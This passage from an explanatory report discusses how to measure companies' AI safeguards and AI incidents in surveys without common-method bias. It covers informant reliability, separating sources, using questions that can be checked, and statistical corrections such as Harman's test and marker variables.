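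An observed −0.3 would therefore suggest either that executives know their AI safeguards and incidents better than HR managers know their HR practices, or that each executive's errors on the two pages were related. The consultancy could find out which by questioning a second person at some of the companies.

### How many people to ask

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of several people's answers. If one person's answer has reliability *r*, the average of *k* people has

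reliability = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.26 and seven people, this is 1.82 ÷ 2.56, or 0.71. With six people, it is 0.68, just below the 0.70 that researchers often treat as a minimum.

| One person | Two people | Four people | Seven people | People needed for 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 13 |
| 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 7 |
| 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 4 |

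In the food service company, about 18 employees on average answered for each job in each unit. Averaging their answers raised the scale's reliability from 0.29 to 0.88, as the formula predicts.

The formula assumes that people make errors independently. Seven executives who all rely on the same quarterly summary will agree and repeat its mistakes. Averaging can also hide real differences. If the claims team monitors its system and the marketing team doesn't, an average of their answers describes neither team. Flynn and colleagues note that researchers usually treat disagreement about a practice as random error, although two people may disagree because they carry it out differently.

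Surveying more people at each company also takes more questionnaires. Seven people at each of 500 companies means 3,500 questionnaires. If errors were purely random, a researcher would be more likely to detect a weak relationship by sending those questionnaires to 3,500 different companies. But she would underestimate the relationship's strength, and with only one person per company she couldn't tell by how much. A sensible compromise is to survey several people at a random subset of companies and one person at each of the others, then use the subset to estimate how reliable a single person's answers are.

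### Which executive answers

The AI surveys don't report interrater reliability, but EY has published results by job title. Its first survey, in March and April 2025, questioned 975 members of the C-suite, the top executives whose titles begin with "chief". EY's Jad Shimaly told Brown and Walsh in *C-suite overconfidence in AI could prove bad for business, says survey* that about a third of them thought their companies had AI risks under control, compared with one in five chief executives (CEOs). The gaps on specific questions were similar. *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (EY, 2025) reports that 18% of CEOs said their organisations had strong controls for fairness and bias, against 33% of the whole C-suite. For compliance with regulations, the figures were 14% and 29%.

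EY does not say that it compared executives from the same company, so the CEOs may have worked at companies with weaker controls. This difference seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, since all the companies had more than $1 billion in revenue and EY surveyed seven kinds of executive across the same 21 countries. A survey that reached more CEOs would probably report weaker controls, even if the companies' controls were the same.

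The effect on a correlation would be smaller. Suppose controls and incidents are unrelated, and CEOs answer for half the companies. Of the CEOs, 18% claim strong controls and 40% report an incident, compared with 33% and 25% of the other executives. Overall, 30% of the companies that claim strong controls would report an incident, compared with 33% of the rest. An analyst can remove this small distortion by comparing executives who have the same title. Differences between executives with the same title distort the results more, and a survey with one informant per company cannot detect them.

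The CEOs may not be the best people to ask, despite their doubts. EY (2025) extended its second survey to 11 roles and asked executives to match controls to five AI risks. Only 12% got all five right. Chief information and technology officers did best, with about a quarter getting all five, compared with 11% of chief risk officers, 6% of CEOs and chief operating officers, and 3% of chief marketing officers.

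Getting all five questions right is a demanding standard. If the questions were equally hard and success on one didn't affect the others, a 12% success rate would correspond to getting about 65% of single questions right, and the CEOs' 6% to about 57%. The test also doesn't show whether executives know which controls their own companies have. Still, an executive who can't tell which control addresses which risk may misread a survey question about either. The executives with the most doubts about their companies' controls were also among the least able to identify the right ones.

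### When one informant is enough

In 2018 the *Journal of Supply Chain Management* published a forum on single-informant surveys, which dominated its field. A review that Flynn and colleagues cite found that 87.8% of the survey research in five leading journals between 2006 and 2012 relied on one informant's perceptions of an organisation.

The case for relying on one informant is strongest in small companies. In *Small and Medium Enterprise (SME) Research in SCM* (2018), Kull, Kotlar and Spring argue that the owner of a small firm may be the only person who knows the answers. A second informant would then add uninformed answers, and a rule requiring one would exclude most businesses. Firms with fewer than 500 employees make up 99.9% of American companies and employ almost half of the private-sector workforce. Taking part in research also disrupts small firms more, because the only person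 who deals with suppliers has to stop to fill in the questionnaire.

Kull and colleagues cite evidence that well-chosen informants can be accurate. A 2012 study found that senior people were most accurate when reporting on recent, objective matters that were important to them. In a study of family businesses, single and multiple informants gave different average scores, but the relationships between variables were much the same. Kull and colleagues also rely on a 1993 article by Kumar, Stern and Anderson, in which suitable single informants' answers correlated at 0.85 on average with combined scores from several informants. A correlation that high doesn't require close agreement between informants if the combined score includes the informant's own answer. Two people whose answers correlate at only 0.45 with each other will each correlate at 0.85 with their average.

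Flynn and colleagues, who edited the journal, complain that researchers often cite the same 1993 article to justify using one informant but overlook its main recommendation, which was to use several. Krause, Luzzini and Lawson (2018) argue in *Building the Case for A Single Key Informant in Supply Chain Management* that using more informants doesn't solve every problem. For instance, when informants contradict each other, a researcher has to decide whom to believe. They argue that the choice between one informant and several should depend on the research question.

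The editors responded with what they called guidelines rather than rules. They would probably accept a single source for research on small firms, one person's decisions or a single department, especially if the outcome was an objective fact closely related to the informant's own work. They would also be lenient with the first study of an important new question. Researchers would have to justify relying on one source if they studied large multinational companies, used someone's perception as the outcome, or studied anything that people in different positions were likely to see differently. The editors were most critical of surveys in which one person answers every question, including questions about relationships between departments or companies.

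EY's survey might deserve some leniency for its novelty, but the executives who answered it work at very large companies, and they reported both the safeguards and the results. In a 12-person insurance brokerage with one chatbot, by contrast, the owner may have chosen the chatbot, set its limits and read every complaint about it, so her answers could be better than an average of her staff's.

At a large company, one informant can still answer for the part she knows. Wright and colleagues recommend narrowing the questions to a single site or type of job and choosing an informant who knows it. The insurer's head of claims could say whether anyone read the alerts from the claims system last week, and how many wrong payments it made last month. The consultancy would need to ask someone else about the marketing chatbot.

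## Designing a survey so that practices and outcomes are measured separately

The same chief operating officer fills in both pages on the same afternoon, one straight after the other, and perhaps by ticking the same kind of box. A procedural remedy changes how researchers collect data to prevent a bias from arising. Most procedural remedies for common-method bias remove only one of the features the two pages share, so a researcher has to work out which one is distorting the answers.

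### Asking someone else about the incidents

If the chief operating officer lists the safeguards and the head of customer complaints counts the incidents, any bias the executive has in the company's favor affects only the list of safeguards. She also can't underreport incidents to match a long list of safeguards. In *Common method variance in international business research*, Chang, van Witteloostuijn and Eden (2010) say that using separate sources is clearly the best option. They edited a journal that received many surveys with only one informant. One study they recommend surveyed employees working abroad but took job performance ratings from company records filed by the employees' supervisors.

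Spurious correlations can still occur, although the editors say that this makes them impossible by definition. Gardner and colleagues' experiment suggests that an executive who knows about an AI failure may still rate her safeguards lower, no matter who counts the failures.

The second source also has to know the answer. The head of complaints knows what customers complain about, but may not hear about a wrong payment that a clerk stopped in time. An outsider who relies on news reports knows even less. Random gaps in the second source's knowledge would weaken the correlation, and detection bias would return if companies with good monitoring also kept more complete complaint records.

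Requiring two informants per company shrinks the sample. Flynn and colleagues describe a study in which researchers recruited 400 buyers at trade shows and asked each to name a counterpart at a major supplier. The researchers obtained 191 names, 156 of those people agreed to an interview, and 141 complete pairs remained. If the consultancy kept the same proportion of its 500 companies, it would have about 176, and chance alone could then produce correlations of up to about ±0.15, compared with ±0.09 for the full sample. Companies may also be more likely to drop out if the second person has more to hide.

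### Splitting the staff at random

A researcher who can reach many people at each company can create two sources of data by randomly splitting the staff who work with AI in half. One half describes the safeguards, the other half reports incidents, and the researcher averages each half's answers. Podsakoff and colleagues mention a study that divided each work unit into seven groups so that each group could rate a different aspect of the unit's climate.

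Suppose eight people at each company take part and their personal biases are unrelated. As in the average given earlier, 41% of the variation in their answers comes from the construct, 24% from the method and the rest from random error. The table shows the correlation the consultancy would observe between safeguards and incidents.

| True correlation | One executive answers both pages | Eight people answer both pages | Four people answer each page |
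|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.24 | −0.06 | 0 |
| −0.3 | −0.36 | −0.32 | −0.22 |

Averaging removes most of the false correlation, because generous and harsh answers cancel out. Splitting the group removes the rest, but each average then comes from only four people and has more random error, so a real correlation of −0.3 appears as −0.22.

A company newsletter praising the company's AI record could still sway answers in both halves. Podsakoff and colleagues point out that researchers also need to show that people in the same organisation agree enough for an average of their answers to be meaningful.

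The consultancy would need 4,000 questionnaires to cover 500 companies this way. With only 500 questionnaires it could cover 62 companies, and chance could produce correlations of up to ±0.25. The design is more practical inside one large organisation. A bank with 100 branches could compare its branches, which would also hold constant many differences between companies.

### Waiting between the two questionnaires

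When only one person can answer, researchers can leave time between the questions about practices and those about outcomes. Respondents then find it harder to recall their earlier answers and match the new ones to them, and a temporary mood has time to pass. Podsakoff and colleagues measured the effect of a delay using 236 correlations from 33 meta-analyses. They divided the average correlation without a delay by the average with one.

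| Predictor and outcome | Average ratio | 20th to 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 1.21 | 1.08 to 1.65 |
| Positive predictor, negative outcome | 0.94 | 0.84 to 1.09 |
| Both negative | 1.44 | 0.79 to 1.47 |
| Negative predictor, positive outcome | 1.22 | 0.88 to 1.46 |

For most pairs, a delay weakened the correlation, but by less than a change of source did. Safeguards are a positive predictor and incidents are a negative outcome, and for pairs of this kind the delayed correlation was slightly stronger on average. By that ratio, the consultancy's −0.3 would become −0.32 with a delay, with a percentile range of −0.28 to −0.36.

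A delay may do so little because the most troublesome biases persist. Podsakoff and colleagues doubt that it counters leniency, response styles or a respondent's general wish to look good. An executive who rates her company generously in January will probably do so again in February and still believe that monitoring prevents incidents.

The length of the gap matters too. Podsakoff and colleagues have reviewed papers that left only an hour between questionnaires, but research has found that a gap of three weeks to a month reduces correlations appreciably and an hour doesn't. If the gap is much longer, the company may have replaced its safeguards or the executive may have left.

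For AI surveys, a better reason to wait is that the second questionnaire can cover incidents that happened after the first. The consultancy could ask about safeguards in January and then, in December, ask about incidents since January. The executive couldn't have adjusted her account of the safeguards to fit incidents that hadn't happened yet, and those incidents couldn't have prompted the company to buy the safeguards. Earlier incidents could still have influenced both her account and the purchase, so the January questionnaire should ask about those as well. Waiting until December to ask about incidents from before January wouldn't help, because the executive would be reporting the same incidents from a worse memory.

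Some companies will not answer the second time, and they are unlikely to be a random sample. If a company's claims system caused a scandal in June, its lawyers may advise against filling in the December questionnaire. If companies with few safeguards have most of the scandals, the survey will lose many of the cases that would have shown the safeguards' value.

The researchers also have to match each company's two sets of answers. They can do this in an anonymous survey if respondents use a code that doesn't identify them. But to match answers with outside records, somebody has to know the company's name, so the researchers can promise confidentiality but not complete anonymity.

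### Distance between questions and different scales

Rearranging a questionnaire takes almost no effort. In 2009 experiments reviewed by Podsakoff and colleagues, Weijters and colleagues found that questions on unrelated subjects correlated at 0.09 when they were side by side and at 0.04 when they were six items apart. Moving the questions apart cut the correlation by more than half, but the difference of 0.05 would explain little of a correlation of −0.3.

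Moving questions apart had a larger effect when they were about the same subject. The correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.35 for pairs worded in the same direction, and from −0.06 to −0.26 for pairs worded in opposite directions. People seem to carry an answer over to the next question even when they ought to reverse it. An executive who has just agreed that her company monitors its AI may similarly keep agreeing when asked whether it has had problems. Moving the questions apart could then strengthen the negative correlation between safeguards and incidents, as a delay did on average.

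Filler questions put distance between questions but also tire respondents. Researchers can instead distract respondents with an unrelated task. In an unpublished experiment that Podsakoff and colleagues describe, researchers tested whether such a task would reduce 39 correlations by as much as a change of source or a two-week delay did. A five-minute task did so for none of them, a seven-and-a-half-minute task for 20, and a ten-minute task for only 12. It is hard to see why ten minutes should work less well than seven and a half, or why either should succeed where an hour's delay fails. Podsakoff and colleagues find the results encouraging but think it is too early to generalise from them.

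Using different response scales for practices and outcomes can also help. Estimates of the relationship between employees' helpfulness and their performance ratings were 39% larger in studies that used the same number of scale points for both. Changing the type of scale has had mixed results, though two studies found that helpful and harmful behaviour at work were more strongly related when people rated their agreement with statements than when they reported how often they did things. The AI survey could ask for the date each safeguard began and the number of incidents, which naturally use different scales.

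Chang and colleagues suggest using software to randomise question order. If the consultancy randomly gave half of the executives the incident page first, it could also test whether the order changed the correlation. None of these changes to the form would alter what an executive believes about her company.

### The World Management Survey

Bloom and Van Reenen's *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries* (2007) separated practices from outcomes more thoroughly than any of the AI surveys described earlier. The two economists' team telephoned plant managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. The project grew into the World Management Survey, which has since covered more than 13,000 companies.

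An interviewer discussed 18 practices with each manager, using open questions. For performance tracking, she asked how the manager monitored production, which measures he used, and what a visitor could learn about each worker's performance by walking round the factory. She kept asking for examples until she could score the practice from 1 to 5 against a written grid, which *Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (Bloom, Genakos and colleagues, 2012) reproduces. A company scored 1 if its tracking was ad hoc and 5 if it tracked performance continuously and told all staff the results.

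The managers didn't know that anyone was scoring them, so they couldn't tailor their answers to get a high score. The interviewers received a company's name and contact details but no financial information. Bloom and Van Reenen chose companies too small for interviewers to have heard of, with a median of 675 employees, so a company's reputation was unlikely to sway its score. The researchers took productivity and profits from company accounts instead of asking the managers.

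They also recorded when each interview took place and who conducted it. Scores were highest for senior managers on Friday mornings and lowest for junior managers on Monday afternoons, and they adjusted for such differences in the analysis.

The one remaining link between the practice and outcome measurements was that the managers knew how well their companies were doing. Bloom and Van Reenen reasoned that if success affected the managers' answers, recent improvements should have the strongest effect, but companies whose productivity had just risen did not score significantly higher. This is some evidence against bias from recent success, but weaker evidence against bias from long-term success, such as in a manager who has worked for a successful company for 20 years.

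To measure reliability, different interviewers spoke to a second manager at 64 of the companies, usually at another plant. The two scores correlated at 0.734, but a larger check of 222 companies found a correlation of only 0.51. When two people scored the same telephone call, their scores correlated at 0.887, so most of the disagreement came from the managers or from real differences between plants. Even 0.51 is about twice the 0.26 reliability of a scale of HR practices at 16 large corporations. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging the scores of three managers would bring reliability above 0.70, while the HR scale would need seven informants.

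In the original study, companies with better management scores were more productive and profitable, and more likely to survive the following year. A company at the upper quartile of management was between 3.2% and 7.5% more productive than one at the lower quartile, depending on what else the analysis controlled for. The difference between the upper and lower quartiles of productivity was 32%, so management scores accounted for roughly a tenth to a quarter of it.

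### From association to cause

Separate measurement makes it more likely that this association is real, but it doesn't show that good management caused the higher productivity. Productive companies may be able to afford better management. Success may also make managers complacent, which would hide some of the benefit. Bloom and Van Reenen tried to isolate the effect of management by using differences in competition and family ownership, assuming that these affect productivity only through management. Their estimate was five times as large as the ordinary one. They admit that the assumption is very strong, and competition could easily raise productivity in other ways, for example by forcing a company to buy better machines.

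In the 2012 analysis, an extra point on the management scale was associated with about 26% higher sales per employee among otherwise similar companies. When Bloom, Genakos and colleagues compared changes within the same companies over time, the figure fell to about 5%. Much of the 26% may therefore reflect lasting differences between companies, such as technology or culture. The 5% is probably too low, because random error makes up a larger share of a change in a score than of the score itself.

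An experiment with Indian textile manufacturers provided better evidence. Researchers gave some plants intensive consulting to help them adopt the management practices, and only collected data from a control group. According to *World Management Survey at 18* (Scur, Sadun and colleagues, 2021), improving management by one standard deviation raised productivity by about 10%, similar to the estimates from surveys. Several years later, the plants still used about half of the practices they had adopted. The experiment supports the surveys' conclusion about management, but it can't validate a correlation between AI safeguards and incidents.

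The method would also be harder to apply to AI safety. Many countries require companies to publish financial accounts, but these don't include AI incidents, so a researcher would need another outside source, such as incident records or insurance claims. It would be hard to find interviewers who knew nothing about OpenAI's record, though easier for a less famous company, such as a medium-sized insurer. A manager might also speak less freely about safety failures than about production targets, particularly if he learned that he was being scored.

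### Questions that somebody could check

At the end of each World Management Survey interview, managers also rated their company's overall management from 1 to 5, excluding their own performance. Bloom, Dorgan and colleagues (2007), in *Management Practice & Productivity*, report that across more than 4,000 firms these ratings were not well correlated with the interview scores or with business performance. The same managers had supplied the information behind the interview scores, so they evidently knew useful facts about their companies even though their overall judgements were poor.

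A questionnaire can ask for facts without an interviewer. In a survey designed with the US Census Bureau, plant managers chose how often they tracked performance from a list that ran from "hourly" to "never". In *International Data on Measuring Management Practices*, Bloom, Lemos and colleagues (2016) put the cost at about $35 per response, compared with $400 to $500 for an interview. The low cost depended on the survey being very large, and the 80% response rate depended on a legal duty to answer. When two managers at the same plant completed the form, their scores correlated at about 0.5, so about half of the variation was error.

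The consultancy could ask for facts in the same way. The table shows three questions rewritten for the insurer. An agent run is one task that an AI agent carries out from start to finish.

| Evaluative statement | Checkable question | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| "We monitor our agents well" | What share of last week's agent runs did a member of staff review? | Log of runs, with the name of the reviewer and the time |
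| "We test AI thoroughly before release" | For your last three releases, when did testing end, and what did you change because of it? | Dated test reports and release records |
| "Our AI rarely causes problems" | How many of last month's claims payments did staff reverse because the AI had made a mistake? | Payment records, with the reason for each reversal |

The chief operating officer can agree with the first statement without looking anything up. To answer the question beside it, she has to find out that staff reviewed 90 of the agents' 1,200 completed runs, or 7.5%. If nobody can produce the number, that is also informative. The question about payments should go to the finance department, so that the person describing the monitoring doesn't also supply the outcome.

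An AI safety survey could also borrow from the World Management Survey. Its *Overview of Management Questions across Sectors* (2010) includes questions about which modern techniques a factory has introduced and how long each has been in place, along with requests for specific examples. For AI safeguards, the starting date would help rule out reverse causation. A later version, the *D-WMS*, scores the implementation, use and monitoring of each practice separately. For example, the insurer might have installed a review system for its agents (implementation) that staff used for 7.5% of runs (use), while nobody checked whether the reviews were any good (monitoring).

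Checkable questions cover only part of the practice or outcome they are meant to measure. A clerk can approve 90 runs in ten minutes without reading them, and a company whose agents only sort emails may have good reason to review very few. The number of reversed payments includes only mistakes that staff noticed, and it should be divided by the number of claims to compare insurers of different sizes. The consultancy would need several checkable questions for each safeguard, and some would not apply to a retailer or a hospital.

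The proof is also of little use if nobody asks for it, so the consultancy could tell all 500 companies in advance that it will ask a random 50 to show their logs. People were less likely to say they had voted when they knew that researchers would check the records, and executives might be similarly careful. Some companies would refuse to take part on those terms, and the consultancy should report how many.

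## Statistical corrections applied after the data are in

The consultancy has its 500 questionnaires back, and reported safeguards and incidents correlate at −0.3. At each company, one executive answered both pages, and it is too late to ask anyone else. A statistical remedy is a calculation that tries to detect or remove a bias after the data are collected. Researchers often use one when a journal's reviewer objects to their data, and the simplest remedies need only the existing answers.

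Most of these remedies use factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables, or factors, that could explain the correlations among answers to many questions. If executives who agree with "we monitor our AI closely" also tend to agree with "we limit who can use it", a single factor might explain both answers. In exploratory factor analysis, a computer finds the weighted combination of answers that captures the most variation, which is the first factor. It then finds the combination that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher decides in advance which questions belong to which factor, and the computer calculates the model's fit, which is how closely it can reproduce the actual correlations.

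### Harman's single-factor test

To run Harman's test, a researcher puts the answers to all the questions, about both practices and outcomes, into one exploratory factor analysis. If the first factor accounts for less than half of the variation, she concludes that common-method bias isn't a serious problem. The test assumes that a bias strong enough to matter would dominate everyone's answers.

A completely spurious result can pass. Suppose the consultancy replaces its ticks and counts with eight statements that executives rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Four are about safeguards and four are about results, such as "our AI rarely causes problems", so a high score is good on both scales. Suppose also that safeguards and results are actually unrelated, and that, as in the averages given earlier, 41% of the variation in each answer comes from the construct and 24% from the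 method, which here means how generously the executive rates.

Two answers on the same subject share both sources, so they correlate at 0.65. Two answers on different subjects share only the generosity, so they correlate at 0.24. With correlations this regular, the first factor's share is the average of one question's correlations with all eight questions, counting its correlation of 1 with itself:

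(1 + 3 × 0.65 + 4 × 0.24) ÷ 8 = 0.489

The survey passes at 48.9%. But the standard correction for random error would raise the correlation between safeguards and results from 0.24 to 0.37 (0.24 ÷ 0.65).

A longer questionnaire makes the test easier to pass. The table shows the effect of adding more four-question scales that are unrelated to each other, when respondents answer them all with the same generosity. In the last two columns, the construct's share stays at 41% and the method's share is raised until the first factor reaches 50%.

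| Unrelated scales | First factor, with 24% method variance | Method variance needed to fail | Spurious correlation at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.9% | 25% | 0.38 |
| 3 | 40.6% | 34% | 0.46 |
| 8 | 30.2% | 44% | 0.52 |

The test can also fail a survey that has no method variance. If the construct accounted for the whole 65%, and safeguards and results truly correlated at 0.6, the first factor would account for 56% of the variation. The size of the first factor doesn't show whether answers correlate because safeguards and results do or because the same person reported both.

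Some researchers instead use confirmatory factor analysis to check whether a one-factor model fits worse than their own model with several factors. In the example, the one-factor model would fit much worse because safeguards and results are different subjects, but the answers about them could still share a bias. Podsakoff and colleagues recommend against both versions of the test in any situation, partly because neither removes bias, even when it finds some.

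### The unmeasured latent factor

A more elaborate technique keeps the factors for safeguards and results and adds another that can influence all eight answers. No question measures this factor directly, so the computer infers it from the correlations among the answers. If adding it improves the model's fit, the researcher concludes that method variance is present and checks whether safeguards and results are still correlated once the model includes it. If the fit doesn't improve, she concludes that method variance isn't a concern.

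In the example above, the extra factor can't improve the fit, because two factors that correlate at 0.37 already reproduce every correlation in the data (0.65 × 0.37 is 0.24). A model in which generosity produces the 0.24 correlation fits exactly as well as one in which safeguards produce it, and no amount of data could distinguish them. The technique can work only if the bias affects some questions more than others.

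The technique has performed poorly in simulations, where researchers know how much bias they have put in. Podsakoff and colleagues report that in a 2009 study, Richardson and two co-authors found that it was right about whether method variance was present only about 41% of the time, which is worse than random guessing at 50%.

A variant for partial least squares, which represents each construct by a weighted sum of the answers to its questions, did no better when *Assessing Common Method Bias* (Chin, Thatcher and Wright, 2012) tested it on simulated data. Its estimates of method variance were negligible whether the data contained a large bias or none. The weighted sums are made of answers that already contain the bias, so the estimated relationships contain it too. The paper found 76 works that had relied on this variant, including seven articles in then-recent issues of a leading information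 systems journal.

When the technique finds a factor, nobody can be sure what it is. It might be generosity, a mixture of several biases, or a real feature of the companies, such as competent management, that improves both safeguards and results. Removing the effect of competent management might even be useful, but a researcher who thought she was removing bias would misreport what she had done. James Conway, a methodologist on the panel that Brannick and colleagues published, objects to the related practice of subtracting the first factor from a set of self-reports because "you don't really know what you're getting rid of". A 2019 simulation by Spector and others found that using one factor to represent several biases can produce larger errors than making no correction.

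### Marker variables

A marker is an extra question that should have nothing to do with the subject of the survey. If answers to it still correlate with answers about safeguards, the shared questionnaire is presumably responsible, and the size of that correlation indicates how much the method adds to all the others. Lindell and Whitney proposed this correction in 2001:

corrected correlation = (observed correlation − marker correlation) ÷ (1 − marker correlation)

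Subtracting the marker's correlation removes the part of the observed correlation that came from the survey method. Dividing by one minus the marker's correlation then rescales the result, because each answer varies less once the method's effect is removed. If safeguards and results correlate at 0.32, and the marker correlates with each at 0.10, the corrected correlation is 0.22 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.24.

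Whether the corrected 0.24 is closer to the truth than the observed 0.32 depends on whether the marker captured all of the bias. A true correlation of 0.2 produces an observed 0.32 when the method accounts for 24% of the variation in each answer. A marker that captured all of this bias would correlate at 0.24 and reduce the 0.32 to 0.11. The marker at 0.10 captured less than half of it. The marker's correlation is also subject to chance. In a survey of 500, a correlation of 0.10 has a margin of error of about 0.09 either way, which alone would put the corrected figure anywhere from 0.16 to 0.31.

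The formula assumes that the method can only push correlations up, but generosity would have made the consultancy's original correlation of −0.3 more negative. Putting −0.3 and 0.10 into the formula gives −0.44, so the correction makes the safeguards look better. To avoid this, the consultancy would have to reverse the scoring of incidents first, so that a high score means few incidents, which would give 0.22.

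A good marker is hard to find because it should be unrelated to the subject of the survey but resemble the other questions in content and format. The researcher should also choose it in advance. In *Does Your Data Suffer from Common Method Variance?*, Miller and Simmering (2022) describe their proposed ideal marker, people's attitude towards the colour blue. An executive who agrees with whatever she reads will probably also agree that blue is a pleasant colour, so the marker should detect that habit.

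A marker variable won't detect an implicit theory, such as the chief operating officer's belief that monitoring prevents incidents. A marker is unrelated to the survey's subject by design, so she has no theory linking monitoring to a question about the colour blue. Her belief distorts only the correlation between monitoring and incidents. The marker correlation could therefore be zero even if the consultancy's result came entirely from executives' beliefs.

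Many researchers choose their marker poorly. *Marker Variable Choice, Reporting, and Interpretation* reviewed 398 articles and 41 dissertations, and found inappropriate markers and inadequate reporting of how researchers chose and used them. Others include no marker and instead subtract the lowest correlation in their data. A long questionnaire will nearly always contain a correlation close to zero, so this removes almost nothing. Newer versions of the marker technique, based on confirmatory factor analysis, more realistically let the bias affect some questions more than others, but they also miss bias from implicit theories.

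### Measuring the suspected bias

Researchers can instead measure the bias they suspect and adjust for it in the analysis. If the consultancy thinks optimism distorts the answers, it can add questions about how optimistic the executives are in general. It then estimates the relationship between safeguards and results with and without optimism in the model.

Suppose generosity in the example consists entirely of optimism and produces the whole correlation of 0.24. Correcting for a perfect measure of optimism would reduce the correlation to zero. If half the variation in the optimism score were random error, an ordinary correction would leave a correlation of 0.14, which would still be statistically significant with 500 companies. If the survey asks several questions about optimism, confirmatory factor analysis can account for the random error and remove more of the bias.

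There is some evidence that these biases may not matter much. In the panel discussion in Brannick and colleagues, another panellist, David Chan, cites several studies that measured influences such as mood, impression management and how much a rater liked the person being rated. They found method variance, but its effect on the relationships of interest was sometimes small or even trivial. These studies were about people at work, not companies' safeguards.

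Correcting for a bias can also remove part of a real effect. An executive may be optimistic about AI because she has seen her company's controls work, and adjusting for her optimism would then remove part of the controls' effect. If the correlation disappears once optimism is in the model, this doesn't prove that optimism caused it. Spector makes this point about mood in general.

Implicit theories are hard to measure, though a few researchers have tried to measure beliefs about leadership. An AI survey could borrow the design of Gardner and colleagues' experiment, in which executives guessed at the practices of imaginary companies. The consultancy could describe a company that had suffered several AI failures and ask each executive how many safeguards it probably had. It would need to add this question before sending out the survey. If safeguards and incidents were related only among executives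 who guessed low, their beliefs would be the likely reason. The relationship would be harder to dismiss if it were just as strong among executives who expected no connection.

### Instrumental variables

Economists use instrumental variables, a technique that can correct for a bias without identifying or measuring it. When a confounder goes unmeasured, ordinary regression mixes its influence with the practice's effect, as *Instrumental Variables in Causal Inference and Machine Learning* (2022) explains. An instrument is a variable that changes the practice, is unrelated to the confounder, and can affect the outcome only through the practice.

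Suppose a software supplier starts switching on monitoring by default for new contracts, and chance determines whether a company's contract came up for renewal before or after the change. Of the companies that renewed afterwards, 80% report monitoring and 27% report an incident, compared with 50% and 30% of those that renewed before. The change raised monitoring by 30 percentage points and lowered incidents by 3, so the estimated effect of monitoring is −3 ÷ 0.30, or a 10-point reduction in the share of companies reporting an incident.

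Generous executives are equally common in both groups, so their generosity can't produce the 3-point difference. Good management can't produce it either, if the renewal date was a matter of luck. But misreporting can still distort the size of the estimate. When executives claim monitoring whether or not they have it, the 30-point figure comes out too small, and dividing by it exaggerates the effect. Detection bias also remains, because the estimate would cover only incidents that companies know about.

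The technique also needs a lot of data. With 250 companies in each group, the 3-point difference has a margin of error of about 8 points. Dividing both by 0.30 gives an estimate of 10 points with a margin of about 26. The consultancy would need roughly 3,500 companies to distinguish a 10-point effect from zero.

Good instruments are rare, and nobody can fully test whether an instrument affects the outcome only through the practice. For this reason, Bloom and Van Reenen were cautious about using competition as an instrument for management. A new AI law would probably change several safeguards at once, as well as what companies are willing to admit, which would make it a poor instrument for any single safeguard.

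### Extra predictors and interactions

Siemsen, Roth and Oliveira (2010), in *Common method bias in regression models with linear, quadratic, and interaction effects*, show that bias from shared method variance generally shrinks when a regression includes other predictors also affected by it. In the example, where generosity alone produces a correlation of 0.24, the coefficient on safeguards falls to 0.19 if the consultancy adds one unrelated scale that executives answer with the same generosity, and to 0.08 with nine such scales. The extra answers together act as a rough measure of generosity, but they don't reduce bias from a belief that concerns only safeguards and incidents.

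Siemsen and colleagues showed that shared method variance cannot create an interaction, such as IBM's finding that the link between the number of AI agents and incidents depends on governance. Suppose an executive overstates her company's governance and leaves two incidents off the form. If she would leave out two whether the company runs 100 agents or 1,000, her bias doesn't change how fast reported incidents rise with the number of agents. Shared method variance can, however, make a real interaction much harder to detect.

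*Interaction Effects May Indeed Be Artifacts of Common Method Variance* (2026) disputes this result, which it calls a common belief in the organisational sciences. The reasoning above can fail if executives leave out a share of their incidents instead of a fixed number. Suppose every company has one incident for every 20 agents, whatever its governance. Frank executives report weak governance and all their incidents, while generous ones report strong governance and half their incidents. As companies go from 200 agents to 1,000, the incidents reported by frank executives rise from 10 to 50, and those reported by generous ones rise from 5 to 25. Incidents appear to rise half as fast under strong governance, which is a milder version of IBM's result.

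A study could still use interactions well by predicting where a safeguard should matter most. Monitoring should prevent more harm at companies whose agents approve payments than at companies whose agents sort emails. Suppose monitoring is associated with a fall in the share of companies reporting an incident from 40% to 25% in the first group, and from 10% to 9% in the second. Executives who left out the same share of incidents everywhere would produce equal proportional falls, but here the falls are 38% and 10%. The consultancy should therefore check that the difference appears in proportions as well as in percentage points, and publish its prediction before looking at the data.

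Such a study would need many companies, because interactions are hard to detect in samples of the usual size. *Honey, Who Shrunk the Standard Errors in my Moderated Multiple Regression?* (2026) points out that surveys often report them anyway, and argues that leaving squared terms out of the analysis can cause errors. For example, if incidents rise faster and faster as a company adds agents, the curve may falsely appear as an effect of governance in an analysis that assumes a straight line.

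### The tests in academic surveys about AI

Academic surveys about AI in business often report several of these tests in a single paragraph. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Accounting Information Systems and Fraud Detection* (2026), a survey of Nigeria's financial services sector, is structured much like the insurer's questionnaire. Its 47 questions covered both practices, such as AI-based prevention and auditing, and an outcome, the effectiveness of fraud detection, and respondents answered all of them on one five-point scale of agreement. The first factor accounted for 34.6% of the variation, and the paper concludes from this that common-method bias was not a major concern.

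The survey measured eight constructs. If they were entirely unrelated and had an average amount of method variance, the first factor would explain about 30% of the variance. The observed 34.6% is close to what one would expect if the practices had nothing to do with the outcome, but one might also expect it if they were related and there were no method variance. The test could have revealed only extreme method variance, around 44% or more if the constructs were unrelated.

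*Dynamic Capabilities for AI-Enabled Exploration* (2026) examines the relationship between companies' use of AI to explore new ideas and how well they innovate, with a single source reporting both. It randomised the order of the questions and then applied three statistical tests. In Harman's test, a single factor explained 28.4% of the variance. Adding an unmeasured latent factor did not improve the model's fit, but the same would happen in the wholly spurious example above.

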